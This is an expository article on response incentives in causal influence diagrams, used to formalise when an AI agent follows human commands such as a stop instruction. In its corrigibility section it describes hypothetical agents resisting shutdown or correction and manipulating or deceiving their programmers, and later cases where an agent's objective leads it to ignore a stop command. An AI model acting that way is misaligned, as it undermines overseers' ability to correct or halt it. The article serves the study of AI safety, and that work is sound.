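# Response incentives and the formal requirement that agents follow human commands

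## Commands and decisions in a causal diagram

In the theory of artificial agents, a variable has a response incentive when every optimal policy (every best rule for turning observations into decisions) changes its decision in response to some change in that variable. AI safety researchers use the concept to define exactly what it means for an agent to follow human commands. The usual model of such an agent is a maximiser, which takes the decision with the highest expected score on a fixed objective. That objective may not mention commands, which raises the question of when a maximiser would act differently because a human told it to.

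The question belongs to the study of corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced the term for an AI system that cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. They did not expect cooperation by default. An agent that maximises a utility function U, a numerical score for outcomes, will in most cases achieve more U if it goes on maximising U in the future. Shutdown and a change of goals therefore both rate poorly by the standard the agent currently applies. It makes no difference if the agent learns that its programmers had meant to install some other function U*, because the switch to U* also rates poorly according to U. Against this background they set out four criteria for a corrigible agent:

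1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, although most utility functions would give it a reason to.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least notifies the programmers.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent it creates must be corrigible too.

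These criteria are informal. Soares and colleagues wrote that they were not yet sure what corrigible behaviour entails. Their mathematics covers the smaller problem of an agent with a shutdown button, for which they wrote a separate list of five desiderata. Nayebi (2026) still takes his definition of corrigibility from that list.

Part of Soares and colleagues' argument explains why later work concentrates on incentives. Suppose the programmers add a penalty for deception to the agent's utility function. The agent still gains from influencing its programmers' beliefs, so the penalty gives it a reason to search for ways of influencing them that the definition of "deception" doesn't cover. Soares and colleagues regarded the search itself as a design failure, even if it finds nothing. They wanted an agent with no such incentive, and building one requires a way to tell which incentives a given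 objective creates.

Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, observes that controllability is a causal notion, since calling a system controllable by a human overseer presumably means that the overseer's instructions have some causal effect on what the system does. On this reading, the first two criteria concern influence in opposite directions. A command should affect the agent's decision, which is what the response incentive describes, and the agent should have no control incentive, meaning no reason to use its decisions to affect the command. Expressing both criteria requires a model that represents cause and effect.

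### Structural causal models and interventions

Probabilities alone do not show what causes what. In an example from Carey, S = 1 means that a sprinkler is working and G = 1 means that the grass is healthy. Both variables equal 1 with probability 0.45, both equal 0 with probability 0.45, and each of the two mixed cases has probability 0.05. Someone who sees healthy grass can infer that the sprinkler is probably working, since P(S = 1 | G = 1) = 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. Someone who lays healthy turf learns nothing about the sprinkler, which still works with probability 0.5. This is written P(S = 1 | do(G = 1)) = 0.5, where "do" marks an intervention that sets a variable's value from outside. Turning on the sprinkler does help the grass, so P(G = 1 | do(S = 1)) = 0.9. The joint probabilities could be the same if grass caused sprinklers, so predicting the effects of these interventions also requires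 knowing the direction of the arrow, S → G.

A structural causal model, in the form due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, makes this precise. It consists of

- endogenous variables V, the ones whose causes the model describes;
- exogenous variables E, which stand for unmodelled background factors, one for each endogenous variable and all independent of one another;
- functions F, one for each endogenous variable, which determine its value from the values of its direct causes (its parents) and its own exogenous variable;
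- a probability distribution P over the exogenous variables.

All the randomness comes from the exogenous variables. Once their values, written ε, are fixed, the functions determine every other variable. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable that depends on it gives a directed graph. The definition rules out cycles, so no variable can cause itself.

The intervention do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions and the distribution P unchanged. X no longer depends on its parents, but everything downstream of X still depends on X. A soft intervention replaces the function for X with a new function that need not be constant. For any other variable D, the potential response D_x(ε) is the value D takes in the altered model when the background is ε, while D(ε) is its value in the original model. If D_x(ε) differs from D(ε) for some background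 ε, D responds to that change in X.

Functions are needed because the comparison between D_x(ε) and D(ε) holds the background fixed. A table of probabilities for each variable would give the effects of interventions, but two models can match on every intervention and still differ on that comparison. Carey illustrates this with a pair of sprinkler models, whose probabilities are adjusted here so that the effects of interventions match exactly. In the first model, 90% of lawns are healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, and the other 10% exactly when it is off. In the second, 80% are healthy exactly when the sprinkler is on, 10% are always healthy and 10% never are. In both models, the grass is healthy with probability 0.9 under do(S = 1) and 0.1 under do(S = 0). If the sprinkler is on half the time, as before, and a lawn is healthy, the probability that the same lawn would be healthy with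 the sprinkler off is 0.1 in the first model and 0.2 in the second.

Nobody can observe one lawn with its sprinkler both on and off at the same moment, so no experiment can use this extra detail to distinguish the two models. Carey notes that some statisticians object to counterfactual quantities for this reason.

### Adding a decision and an objective

The model so far has no agent, but we can add one with an influence diagram. *Influence Diagram Retrospective* (Howard and Matheson, 2005) dates these diagrams to the mid-1970s, when they replaced awkward manipulations of decision trees. An influence diagram is a directed acyclic graph with three types of nodes. Chance nodes represent facts and events that the agent does not directly choose. Decision nodes represent the agent's choices. Utility nodes carry real numbers, and the agent tries to maximize their expected sum. By convention, utility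 nodes have no outgoing arrows.

Arrows into a chance or utility node show what that node depends on, while an arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the variable at the arrow's tail before it decides. The parents of a decision are therefore exactly the agent's observations. If a command has an arrow into the decision, the agent sees the command, but the arrow does not require the agent to act on it.

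In the original influence diagrams, arrows between chance nodes expressed only probabilistic dependence. In *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, first presented in 1994, Heckerman and Shachter (2013) showed how this can mislead. If a diagram of a bet on a fair coin leaves out the coin, it needs no arrow from the bet to winning, since the chance of winning is one half whether the bet is on heads or tails. Yet on any particular toss, a different bet would have changed whether the bettor won. They coined the term "causal influence diagram" for diagrams that meet an added condition: once a variable's parents have taken their values, the agent's decisions make no further difference to it.

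That condition constrains only what lies downstream of a decision, but commands and the human wishes behind them lie upstream. Everitt, Carey and colleagues therefore needed a stronger notion in *Agent Incentives* (2021), one in which every arrow is causal. They built on a 2002 proposal by the statistician Philip Dawid, who had combined decision nodes with structural functions. The result, the structural causal influence model, is a structural causal model in which some variables are marked as decisions and some as utilities, and the decisions have no functions.

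The agent supplies the missing function, which is called its policy and written π. A policy takes the agent's observations, plus an exogenous variable that allows for random choice, and returns a decision. Every endogenous variable then has a function, so the influence model M becomes an ordinary structural causal model, M_π. Interventions and potential responses work in M_π as they did for the sprinkler. The policy's expected utility is the expected sum of the utility nodes in M_π, and a policy is optimal if no other policy has higher expected utility. There can be several optimal policies, for instance when two decisions are equally good.

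The agent's policy comes before the intervention, so the agent cannot choose a new policy in light of it. *Causality a brief introduction* (Hammond, Everitt and colleagues) contrasts this with an intervention that the agent hears about in advance and can plan around. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues) calls the first kind a post-policy intervention and the second a pre-policy intervention. A post-policy intervention can still change an agent's decision, because it may alter what the agent observes, and the policy may prescribe a different decision for the new observation. Throughout, an agent "responds" to a command in this sense.

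### Objectives instead of internals

Decision analysts drew influence diagrams to help people decide well. *Agent Incentives* instead uses them to study machine learning systems. The analyst writes down a system's objective and environment, then works out how a system that does well on that objective must behave. The underlying idea appears earlier in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), which gives the example of an agent that learns to play the video game Pong. The agent has an incentive to send the ball where its opponent cannot reach it, and to find out where those places are. Neither aim need be stated in the objective, because both follow from the objective and the way the game works.

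Everitt, Fox and colleagues, writing for a research group on causal incentives, point out that incentives capture forces on a system's behaviour without requiring a full understanding of its internal workings. This makes incentive analysis attractive for safety work. The approach rests on a related view of agency. MacDermott and colleagues describe a goal-directed system as one that acts as if it had preferences, and they take the main evidence to be that it adapts its behaviour when the consequences of that behaviour change. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) apply a similar behavioural test to groups in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, and ask when several agents together count as one.

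The method yields conclusions about optimal policies. Real systems can fall short of optimal, and Everitt, Fox and their co-authors note that behaviour also depends on factors such as computational limits and the choice of learning algorithm. The analyst must also draw the diagram's arrows correctly. *Agent Incentives* acknowledges this, but adds that in incentive design many of the causal relationships follow directly from how the designers set up the agent and its objective. That seems fair for what an agent observes and what it is rewarded for, but less so for the human side of the diagram, where the arrow from a person's wishes to their commands is an assumption about how people behave.

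### Reading information flow from the graph

Some conclusions follow from the graph alone, without the functions or probabilities. We can draw them using d-separation, which tests whether knowing one variable can give information about another when the values of a set of other variables, Z, are already known. Information can travel along a path both with and against the causal arrows. For example, rain causes wet ground, and wet ground is evidence of rain. Whether information gets through depends on each middle node along the path, which fits one of three patterns.

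A chain, A → B → C, is open when B is unknown and closed when B is in Z. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper describes a system that recommends a daily calorie intake. The user's physical activity affects a step count, and a program estimates walking distance from the step count alone. The distance estimate is informative about physical activity only through the step count, so it adds nothing for someone who already knows the count.

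In a fork, A ← B → C, one variable affects two others. For example, physical activity affects both the step count and the user's fitness. A high step count therefore suggests good fitness, although the count itself does not affect fitness. If we already know how active the user is, the step count adds no information about their fitness. Like a chain, a fork is open unless B is in Z.

*Collider, A → B ← C.* A collider reverses the rule, as it is closed by default and opens when Z contains B or a descendant of B. For example, burglars and small earthquakes can both set off an alarm, but the two are generally unrelated. Once the alarm has gone off, though, learning of an earthquake makes a burglary less likely, because the earthquake explains the alarm. A phone call from the security company is a descendant of the alarm, and knowing about the call also opens the collider because it is evidence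 that the alarm went off.

One closed node closes the whole path. If Z closes every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates X from Y, written X ⊥ Y | Z, and X and Y are independent given Z in every model with that graph, whatever its functions and probabilities. If some path stays open, X and Y are dependent given Z in almost all models with that graph, and the exceptions require numbers that happen to cancel. In everything analysts later derive from the graph, they can likewise rule out an effect when every path is closed, but an open path shows only that an effect is possible.

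### A user, a command and a task

The rest of the analysis uses a small example. An agent is carrying out a task for a user, who may or may not want it to continue. The user gives a command, and the agent sees it and either continues or stops.

| Variable | Node type | Values | What determines it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, the user's wish | chance | 1 = wants the task continued, 0 = does not | background factors |
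| H, the command | chance, observed by the agent | 1 = continue, 0 = stop | matches L with probability 0.9 |
| D, the decision | decision | 1 = continue, 0 = stop | the agent's policy, given H |
| U, the utility | utility | +1, −1 or 0 | D and L |

The agent scores +1 if it continues and the user wanted it to, −1 if it continues and the user did not, and 0 if it stops. The causal diagram is L → H → D → U, with another arrow L → U, where L is what the user wants, H is the user's command, D is the agent's decision, and U is its score. The arrow H → D means that the agent observes the command before deciding. It never observes what the user wants directly, so there is no arrow from L to D. There is also no arrow from H to U, because the agent is not rewarded for obeying the command in itself.

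In the structural model, the command H has its own background variable, which is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. H = L when this variable is 0, and H = 1 − L when it is 1. The value 1 covers anything that makes people give the wrong instruction, such as a slip of the hand or a misunderstanding of the task. The probability that the user wants the task continued, P(L = 1), is unspecified for now.

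All three patterns occur in this graph. L → H → D is a chain, H ← L → U is a fork, and D → U ← L is a collider. Two paths run from the command to the utility. The path through the decision, H → D → U, closes once D is known. The path through the user's wish, H ← L → U, stays open because the agent does not observe L, so a command can still be informative about the utility of a given decision.

The intervention do(H = 0) issues the stop command regardless of what the user wants, and leaves L and the policy unchanged. Since the agent observes only H, which has two values, it has four deterministic policies: always continue, always stop, do what the command says, or do the opposite. Suppose the user wants the task continued and says so. If the agent's policy is to do what the command says, D is 1 without the intervention and D_{H=0} is 0, so the decision responds to the command. If its policy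 is to always continue, both are 1, and the agent continues even though it observes the stop command.

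## What a response incentive is

In the example of the user, the command and the task, whether the decision responds to the command depends on the agent's policy. A response incentive exists when the objective settles the matter. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give the definition in two steps, for a model with a single decision D:

- A policy responds to a chance variable X if some intervention do(X = x) and some setting ε of the background variables give D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε).
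- X has a response incentive if all optimal policies respond to X.

Any policy, good or bad, can respond to a variable, but a response incentive is a property of the objective and the environment. An analyst can therefore look for one before anyone has trained an agent.

### The command at a prior of 0.7

Suppose the user in the example wants the task continued with probability P(L = 1) = 0.7. The agent sees "continue" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 and "stop" with probability 0.34. After "continue", the user really wants the task continued with probability 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95, so continuing is worth about 0.91. After "stop", that probability is 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21, so continuing is worth about −0.59. Stopping is worth 0 either way. The four deterministic policies score as follows.

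| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| Do what the command says | 0.6 |
| Always continue | 0.4 |
| Always stop | 0 |
| Do the opposite of the command | −0.2 |

A policy that usually obeys but sometimes disobeys at random scores less than 0.6, because each disobedient choice replaces a better decision with a worse one. Every optimal policy therefore obeys. In a background where the user wants the task continued and says so, the agent continues, but under do(H = 0) it stops. The definition requires only one such case, so the command has a response incentive.

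The user's wish, L, does too. The agent never sees L, but L affects its decision through the user's command. In the same background, do(L = 0) makes the user want the task stopped, so they say "stop" and the agent stops.

In the one case in ten where the user gives the wrong command, the agent responds to L by doing the opposite of what the user wants. A user who wants the task continued says "stop" by mistake, and the agent stops. If that user had wanted it stopped, the same mistake would have produced "continue", and the agent would have continued. The definition counts this as a response too, because it requires only that the decision change with L.

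### What the definition requires

"Some intervention" means that a single value of X can be enough. If a command had ten levels of urgency and only the highest made the agent stop, the agent would still respond to the command. Similarly, "some setting of the background variables" sets no minimum for how often the response must occur.

A variable has a response incentive only if all optimal policies respond to it. Everitt and colleagues, in their article for the causal incentives group, describe Mr Jones, who decides whether to water his lawn after seeing the weather forecast and whether the newspaper has come. If watering and not watering are equally good on some days, he could base his decision on those days on whether the newspaper has come and lose nothing, so an optimal policy can respond to the newspaper. But another optimal policy ignores it, so the newspaper has no response incentive.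 The forecast has one, and so does the weather if the forecast reflects it.

The intervention may set X to a value it never takes by itself. Everitt and colleagues use such an intervention in one of their proofs, where a variable always equals 1 and the intervention sets it to 0. As another example, suppose the user's command reaches the agent over a radio link that never fails, but that would deliver a blank message if it did. Since blank messages never occur, optimal policies can treat them in any way, but no policy can always follow the lost command. Cutting the link changes the decision of a policy that continues after a blank message whenever the user said "stop", and of a policy that stops whenever the user said "continue". Every optimal policy therefore responds to the link, so the link has a response incentive even though its state never varies.

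The example also illustrates the order of the definition's clauses. Each optimal policy must respond to some change in some background, but the background may differ between policies.

### Why the policy stays fixed

The intervention comes after the agent has its policy. This matters for commands because an agent that could plan around the intervention would behave differently. Suppose the agent learned in advance that somebody would force the command to "stop" regardless of what the user wanted. The command would then be no evidence of the user's wish, and continuing would be worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The best policy would be to continue, even though the same objective favours obeying a "stop" that usually reflects the user's wish.

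A person who tells a deployed system to stop is normally in the first situation, because the system already has its policy and cannot tell this "stop" from any other. If it can tell them apart, for instance because commands sent during a test look different, then the feature that distinguishes them is another observation and belongs in the diagram.

Fixing the policy also excludes variables that cannot affect the agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent cannot see the command and, at a prior of 0.7, always continues. Once it is running, a change in what the user wants has no effect on its decision. If the agent could instead choose its policy after learning of do(L = 0), it would choose to stop, and L would appear to influence it.

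### Earlier and later wordings

Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) first gave the definition a year earlier, in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*. They asked which changes in the world a decision-maker has both the ability and the interest to respond to. In their example, a lecturer is deciding whether to put a lecture online to improve students' test results. The number of graduate students in the class has a response incentive because the lecturer knows it and it bears on the decision. The lecturer also knows the reviews of their own latest paper, but these have no response incentive because they have no bearing on the students' results. Student illness does affect the results, but it has no response incentive because the lecturer cannot know about it in advance.

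The 2021 version splits the one-sentence 2020 definition into two sentences, and both versions pick out the same variables. Separating the steps lets us say that a particular policy responds to a command even when the policy is not optimal, which is useful for describing real systems.

A 2024 version also allows soft interventions and applies to sets of variables as well as single ones. Allowing soft interventions does not change which variables qualify. In any one background, a soft intervention gives X some value x, and do(X = x) would have the same effect on the decision. A variable qualifies if the decision responds in even one background, so any variable that qualifies under soft interventions also qualifies under the simpler kind.

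A set of variables can have a response incentive even when none of its members does. Suppose the user's command appears on two screens, which always agree. An agent can do as well as possible by following either screen and ignoring the other. Neither screen has a response incentive, because for each of them some optimal policy ignores it. But if both screens change from "continue" to "stop", every optimal policy stops, so the pair has a response incentive. An analyst who checked backup channels one at a time could therefore wrongly conclude that the agent had no incentive to respond to commands.

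### Materiality and value of information

Several older concepts sound similar to a response incentive. Shachter (2016), in *Decisions and Dependence in Influence Diagrams*, distinguishes three meanings of "dependence" when some of the variables are decisions: responsiveness, materiality and ordinary statistical dependence. None is quite the same as a response incentive.

An observation is material if removing the arrow from it to the decision lowers the agent's best attainable expected utility. In the running example, the command is material because the agent can achieve 0.6 with it but only 0.4 without it, when the best policy is to always continue.

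A variable that the agent does not observe has positive value of information if it would become material once we added an arrow from it to the decision. An agent that could see L, the user's wish, would continue exactly when the user wanted it to and would score 0.7. That is 0.1 more than it can score when it sees the command but not L, so L has positive value of information.

Materiality and value of information both compare how well the best policy does in one environment with how well the best policy does in another. A response incentive concerns what the agent does in a single environment. Two variants of the example show that either value of information or a response incentive can be present without the other.

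In one variant, the designers reward the agent for obedience itself. It scores +1 for continuing after "continue", −1 for continuing after "stop", and 0 for stopping. The agent already sees the command, so learning L, what the user wants, cannot raise its score, and L has no value of information. L still has a response incentive, because a change in what the user wants changes the command, and every optimal policy follows the command.

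In the other variant, the original reward applies but the agent cannot see the command. Learning L would raise the best attainable score from 0.4 to 0.7, so L has value of information. But L has no response incentive, because nothing the agent observes depends on L. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with two versions of a university admissions system, where the variable is an applicant's race.

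They present the response incentive as a generalisation of materiality, because a material observation influences optimal decisions. The generalisation is not exact. Suppose the user encrypts the command with a random key that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the key is 0, the message is the same as the command, and if the key is 1, it is the reverse. The agent sees the key and the message. Without the key the message is useless, so the key is material. If the key had been different, the user would have sent the opposite message, and the agent would have decoded it to the same command and made the same decision. The key affects the decision both directly and through the message, and the two effects cancel. Every optimal policy therefore uses the key, but none responds to it in the sense of the definition.

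### The pilot with a broken altimeter

Everitt and colleagues defined the "observation incentive" in their 2019 paper, before the response incentive was introduced. A variable has an observation incentive if the agent can achieve higher expected utility with an arrow from that variable to its decision than without one. In other words, the variable has positive value of information. If the agent observes the variable, they took the incentive to mean that the optimal decision may depend on it. If the agent does not observe the variable, the incentive means that access to it may help the agent do better.

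Carey and colleagues objected that the definition includes things the agent cannot achieve. A pilot has an observation incentive for altitude even if the plane's altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. Suppose the altimeter is stuck at 3,000 feet. Knowing the true altitude would help the pilot avoid mountains, so the altitude has value of information. But if the plane were 1,000 feet lower, the altimeter would still show 3,000, and a pilot with nothing else to go on would fly the same way, so the altitude has no response incentive. It can have one if the altimeter works, because a change in altitude then changes the reading the pilot acts on.

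Carey and colleagues concluded that the older definition overstates the incentives that shape an agent's policy. The definition can also miss some of these incentives. For example, when the designers reward the agent for obedience itself, the user's wish has no observation incentive but still affects every optimal decision.

The older notion, value of information, is still useful when the diagram may be incomplete. Everitt and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an agent may find a way to observe something its designers thought was hidden, as when a poker player peeks at an opponent's cards. The pilot might ask air traffic control for the altitude by radio. If the analyst left the radio out of the diagram, the diagram would show no response incentive, but the value of information would still show that the pilot has a reason to look for another source.

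### Correlation and responsiveness

A variable can predict the decision well without having a response incentive. Suppose the user accurately records their wish in a diary that the agent cannot read. The agent continues with probability 0.9 when the diary says "continue" and with probability 0.1 when it says "stop". But if somebody altered the diary, neither the user's wish nor the command would change, and the agent would still continue with probability 0.66. Conversely, the radio link has a response incentive even though it never varies and so is not correlated with anything.

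The word "responsiveness" is more likely to cause confusion. Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* defines a variable as responsive to a decision if, in some possible state of the world, the variable would take different values under different choices. A response incentive concerns the opposite direction, how the decision responds to a variable. In the running example, the utility U is responsive to the decision, but the command and the user's wish are not.

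Heckerman and Shachter add that a decision maker cannot observe a responsive variable before making the choice. So no variable in a single-decision diagram can both be responsive to the decision and have a response incentive, since it would have to be both a cause and an effect of that decision. If an agent makes two decisions, however, its earlier decision can influence a command that its later decision responds to.

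### How large a response?

The definition doesn't measure the size of a response, so a response incentive can exist even when the agent rarely responds. In another variant of the example, the agent can read the user's wish directly, except on one day in a thousand, when the reading is blank. On most days it acts on the reading and ignores the command. On a blank day its best option is still to obey, so every optimal policy responds to the command, and the command has a response incentive, just as it does for the original agent. But if somebody issues the stop command on a random day, the original agent stops with probability 1, while this agent stops with a probability of only about 0.30, almost entirely because the user wanted it to stop anyway.

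A response incentive also does not specify the direction of the response. If users gave the wrong command nine times out of ten, the optimal policy would be to do the opposite of what they commanded, and the command would still have a response incentive. Finding a response incentive therefore does not show that the agent follows commands.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge in *Agent Incentives* that their results do not help to compare the strengths of different incentives. Their later article says that graphical analysis can only distinguish agents that have an incentive to respond from agents that do not. They suggest that further work could address when an agent will respond appropriately.

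An analyst who has the full model can compute how strongly an agent responds to a command, as well as whether it responds at all. One measure is the probability that do(H = 0) changes the decision, which is 0.66 for the original agent and 0.00066 for the agent with the direct reading. Another is the expected utility the agent would lose by ignoring the command, which is 0.2 for the original agent and 0.0002 for the other. The two measures agree here, but multiplying all the utilities by a thousand would make the loss a thousand times larger without changing the agent's behaviour. The probability is more relevant to someone who needs a stop command to work, and if there are several optimal policies, the cautious choice is to use the lowest probability among them.

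*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, November 2026) proposes "incentive elasticity", a graded measure with a similar name to the response incentive but a different subject. It is one of several metrics the paper proposes for personal AI agents that run for long periods. The incentives are resources and permissions, such as a larger thinking budget, that the operator grants according to the agent's verified results. An incentive that does not enter the agent's decision problem has zero elasticity. In an experiment with two language models, 60 tasks and 240 runs, Su found that motivational wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Allocating resources to suit the task raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%.

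Su's approach and the response incentive both consider whether changing something changes an agent's behaviour. But a larger thinking budget increases what the agent can do, whereas a command changes only what it observes. Su also measures particular agents, while a response incentive is a claim about all optimal policies. Elasticity therefore does not provide the missing measure of how strongly an agent responds to commands.

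The yes-or-no notion of a response incentive is most useful for showing that an incentive is absent. If a command has no response incentive, at least one optimal policy makes the same decision whatever the command, so designers cannot count on the objective to produce an agent that responds to it. This holds however they measure the size of an incentive, and they can often tell from the graph alone that there is none.

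## Reading a response incentive off the diagram

For a variable to have a response incentive, a change in it must be able to reach something the agent observes, and that observation must be able to improve the agent's decision. An analyst can check both conditions without knowing any functions or probabilities. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues give a test for a variable X in a diagram with one decision D:

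1. Find the utility nodes downstream of D. The agent's choice makes no difference to any others.
2. For each observation W, look for an open path between W and those utility nodes when D and all the other observations are known. If there is one, W is a requisite observation. If there is none, W is nonrequisite.
3. Delete the arrow into D from every nonrequisite observation. The resulting diagram is the minimal reduction.
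4. Look for a directed path from X to D in the minimal reduction, meaning a path whose arrows all point towards D.

An observation W is nonrequisite if W ⊥ U_D | {D} ∪ Pa(D) \ {W}, where ⊥ denotes d-separation, U_D is the set of utility nodes downstream of D, and Pa(D) is the set of observations. A diagram admits an incentive if at least one model with that diagram has it. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram admits a response incentive on X if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to D.

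In the running example, the command H is the only observation. The path H ← L → U stays open when D is known, so H is requisite. The directed paths H → D and L → H → D therefore remain, and the diagram admits a response incentive on the command and on the user's wish. Without the arrow L → U, the agent's score no longer depends on what the user wants, and the only path from the command to the utility is H → D → U, which closes once D is known. The command is then nonrequisite, so step 3 deletes the arrow H → D. Some optimal policy ignores the command, whatever the functions and probabilities are.

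The 2020 theorem of Carey and colleagues has no reduced diagram. It requires three things instead:

- a directed path from X to some observation W;
- a directed path from D to some utility node U;
- an open path between W and U when D and the other observations are known.

The two versions are equivalent. If the minimal reduction has a directed path from X to D, the last arrow on that path comes from a requisite observation W. The second and third conditions hold because W is requisite, and the first holds because the rest of the path runs from X to W. Conversely, if the three conditions hold, W is requisite and the arrow W → D stays. The path from X to W also stays, because step 3 deletes only arrows into D, and a path to W through D would form a cycle with W → D.

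### The lawn example

Everitt and colleagues' diagram of Mr Jones and his lawn has two observations, the forecast and the newspaper, and one decision, the sprinkler. The weather affects both the forecast and the grass. The sprinkler and the groundwater level also affect the grass, but Mr Jones can't observe the groundwater level. The utility is the greenness of the grass.

The forecast is requisite because of the path forecast ← weather → grass. Mr Jones does not see the weather itself, so this path stays open.

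Two paths lead from the newspaper to the grass. The first, newspaper → sprinkler → grass, is closed because the sprinkler decision is known. The second is newspaper → sprinkler ← forecast ← weather → grass, where the sprinkler is a collider, so knowing its value opens the path at that point. For example, if Mr Jones waters the lawn only when the newspaper is late or the forecast is dry, someone who sees him watering when the paper came on time can infer that the forecast was dry. But Mr Jones already knows the forecast, which closes the path. The newspaper is therefore nonrequisite, and its arrow to the sprinkler is removed.

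| Variable | Directed path to the sprinkler in the minimal reduction | Does the diagram admit a response incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | forecast → sprinkler | Yes |
| Weather | weather → forecast → sprinkler | Yes |
| Newspaper | none, since step 3 deletes its arrow | No |
| Groundwater | none, since it affects only the grass | No |

Deleting arrows also shortens the search for an optimal policy. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) gives this as its first reason for studying such tests. If the forecast, the newspaper and the decision each have two possible values, Mr Jones has 16 deterministic policies to compare. Deleting the arrow from the newspaper to the decision leaves him with 4.

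### Proof that a negative result is reliable

A test is sound if it never rules out an incentive that some model with the diagram has. To prove soundness, we assume that the minimal reduction has no directed path from X to D and show that every model with the original diagram has at least one optimal policy that does not respond to X.

The observations that step 2 finds nonrequisite are also useless together, even though it checks them one at a time. If two screens always agree because both copy the command H, which the agent does not see directly, the agent can ignore either screen but not both. The graphical check keeps both arrows because the path from either screen back through H and L to the utility stays open even when the other screen is known, which makes both screens requisite.

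The general argument is by contradiction. Suppose there were an open path from a utility node downstream of D to some nonrequisite observation, given only D and the requisite observations. Let A be the first nonrequisite observation on the path, starting from the utility node. The part of the path between the utility node and A contains no other nonrequisite observation, so learning the values of the others cannot close it. It would therefore be open given D and all the other observations, which would make A requisite.

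*An optimal policy can ignore the nonrequisite observations.* For each combination r of values of the requisite observations, a policy can choose the decision with the highest expected utility given r, breaking ties in some fixed way. By the previous step, the nonrequisite observations add no information about the utility of any decision once r is known, so no policy that uses them can do better. Utility nodes that are not downstream of D take the same values under every policy, so this policy is optimal.

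Everitt and colleagues build this policy slightly differently. They take any optimal policy and always give it the same fixed values for the nonrequisite observations. This construction needs a small correction when those values never occur together with some r, because an optimal policy can do anything in a situation that never arises. Choosing the decision separately for each r avoids the problem.

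This policy does not respond to X. An intervention on X can change only variables downstream of X, and none of the requisite observations is downstream of X, because otherwise the minimal reduction would contain a directed path from X to D. The policy therefore receives the same inputs and makes the same decision, so D_x(ε) = D(ε) for every value x and every background ε. Since one optimal policy does not respond to X, there is no response incentive on X.

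### Why dependence is not enough

The test is useful because it is also complete, meaning that whenever it finds a path, some model with that diagram has the incentive. Soundness alone is not enough, since a test that never ruled anything out would also be sound. Completeness does not follow from the corresponding fact about d-separation, that an open path between two variables makes them dependent in at least one model, because an observation can be informative about the utility without being useful for the decision.

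Suppose a diagram has the arrows W → D, W → U and D → U, where W is a fair coin with values 0 and 1, D is also 0 or 1, and U = D + W. An agent that sees W = 1 expects one more unit of utility from the same decision than one that sees W = 0, so W and U are dependent given D. Yet D = 1 is the best choice in both cases, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring W.

Now suppose that U = 1 if D = W and U = 0 otherwise. An agent that sees the coin can always score 1 by copying W, so every optimal policy does this. An agent that doesn't see the coin scores 0.5 on average whatever it does. The diagram is the same in both models, but only the second has a response incentive on W. Proving completeness requires a model of the second kind for every diagram in which the test finds a path.

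Nielsen and Jensen tried to prove a similar result in 1999, about the observations an agent needs to decide well. Everitt and colleagues found two faults in the attempt. The first is that Nielsen and Jensen's criterion treats all the observations as known, including the one under test, but not the decision. Read literally, it would count even the command in the running example as unneeded, because a variable that is already known can provide no new information.

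The second fault is more serious. Nielsen and Jensen inferred that an observation is needed from the utility's dependence on it. The model with U = D + W is a counterexample. Dependence does not even guarantee that the observation changes expected utility. For example, an observation might reveal only whether the agent faces a guaranteed payoff of 0 or an even bet between +1 and −1, both of which have an expected utility of 0.

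### A model for every diagram

The construction in the appendix of *Agent Incentives* generalises the coin-matching game. Suppose the minimal reduction contains a directed path from X through an observation W to D. Because W is requisite, the diagram also contains a directed path from D to some utility node U, and a path between W and U that is open given D and the other observations.

The open path may change direction several times. It then alternates between forks, S⁰, S¹, …, Sᵐ, and colliders, C¹, …, Cᵐ, where each collider Cⁱ lies between Sⁱ⁻¹ and Sⁱ. Since the path is open, each collider must have a descendant among the observations, Oⁱ, or be an observation itself. Everitt and colleagues assign values as follows:

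- Each fork Sⁱ is an independent fair coin with values +1 and −1.
- Each collider is the product of its two neighbours, Cⁱ = Sⁱ⁻¹ × Sⁱ, and Oⁱ copies it. The agent therefore learns whether neighbouring coins agree, but not what they show.
- X always equals 1, and W = X × S⁰. As long as nobody intervenes on X, W shows the first coin.
- The utility is U = Sᵐ × D, so the agent scores 1 if its decision matches the last coin and −1 if it chooses the opposite value.

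The agent can work out the last coin by multiplying its observations: W × O¹ × … × Oᵐ = Sᵐ, because every other coin appears twice in the product and its square is 1. For example, suppose there are two coins, with S⁰ = +1 and S¹ = −1. The agent sees W = +1 and O¹ = −1, multiplies them and correctly chooses −1. An optimal policy therefore always scores 1.

Setting X = 0 by intervention makes W = 0, which hides the first coin. The agent may still know which coins agree, but all of them could be reversed without changing anything it sees. Its decision is therefore independent of the last coin, so Sᵐ × D averages 0 under any policy. Without the intervention, that average is 1 under any optimal policy. So for every optimal policy, the intervention must change the decision in at least one background.

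In some diagrams, X and the first coin are the same node, so the construction makes X a random coin instead of a constant. The value 0 is especially important in this case. In the earlier example of an encrypted command, the random key has no response incentive, because reversing it also reverses the message. But the diagram admits one, because the key could have a third value, 0. Setting the key to 0 blanks the message as well, which leaves the agent with nothing to decode.

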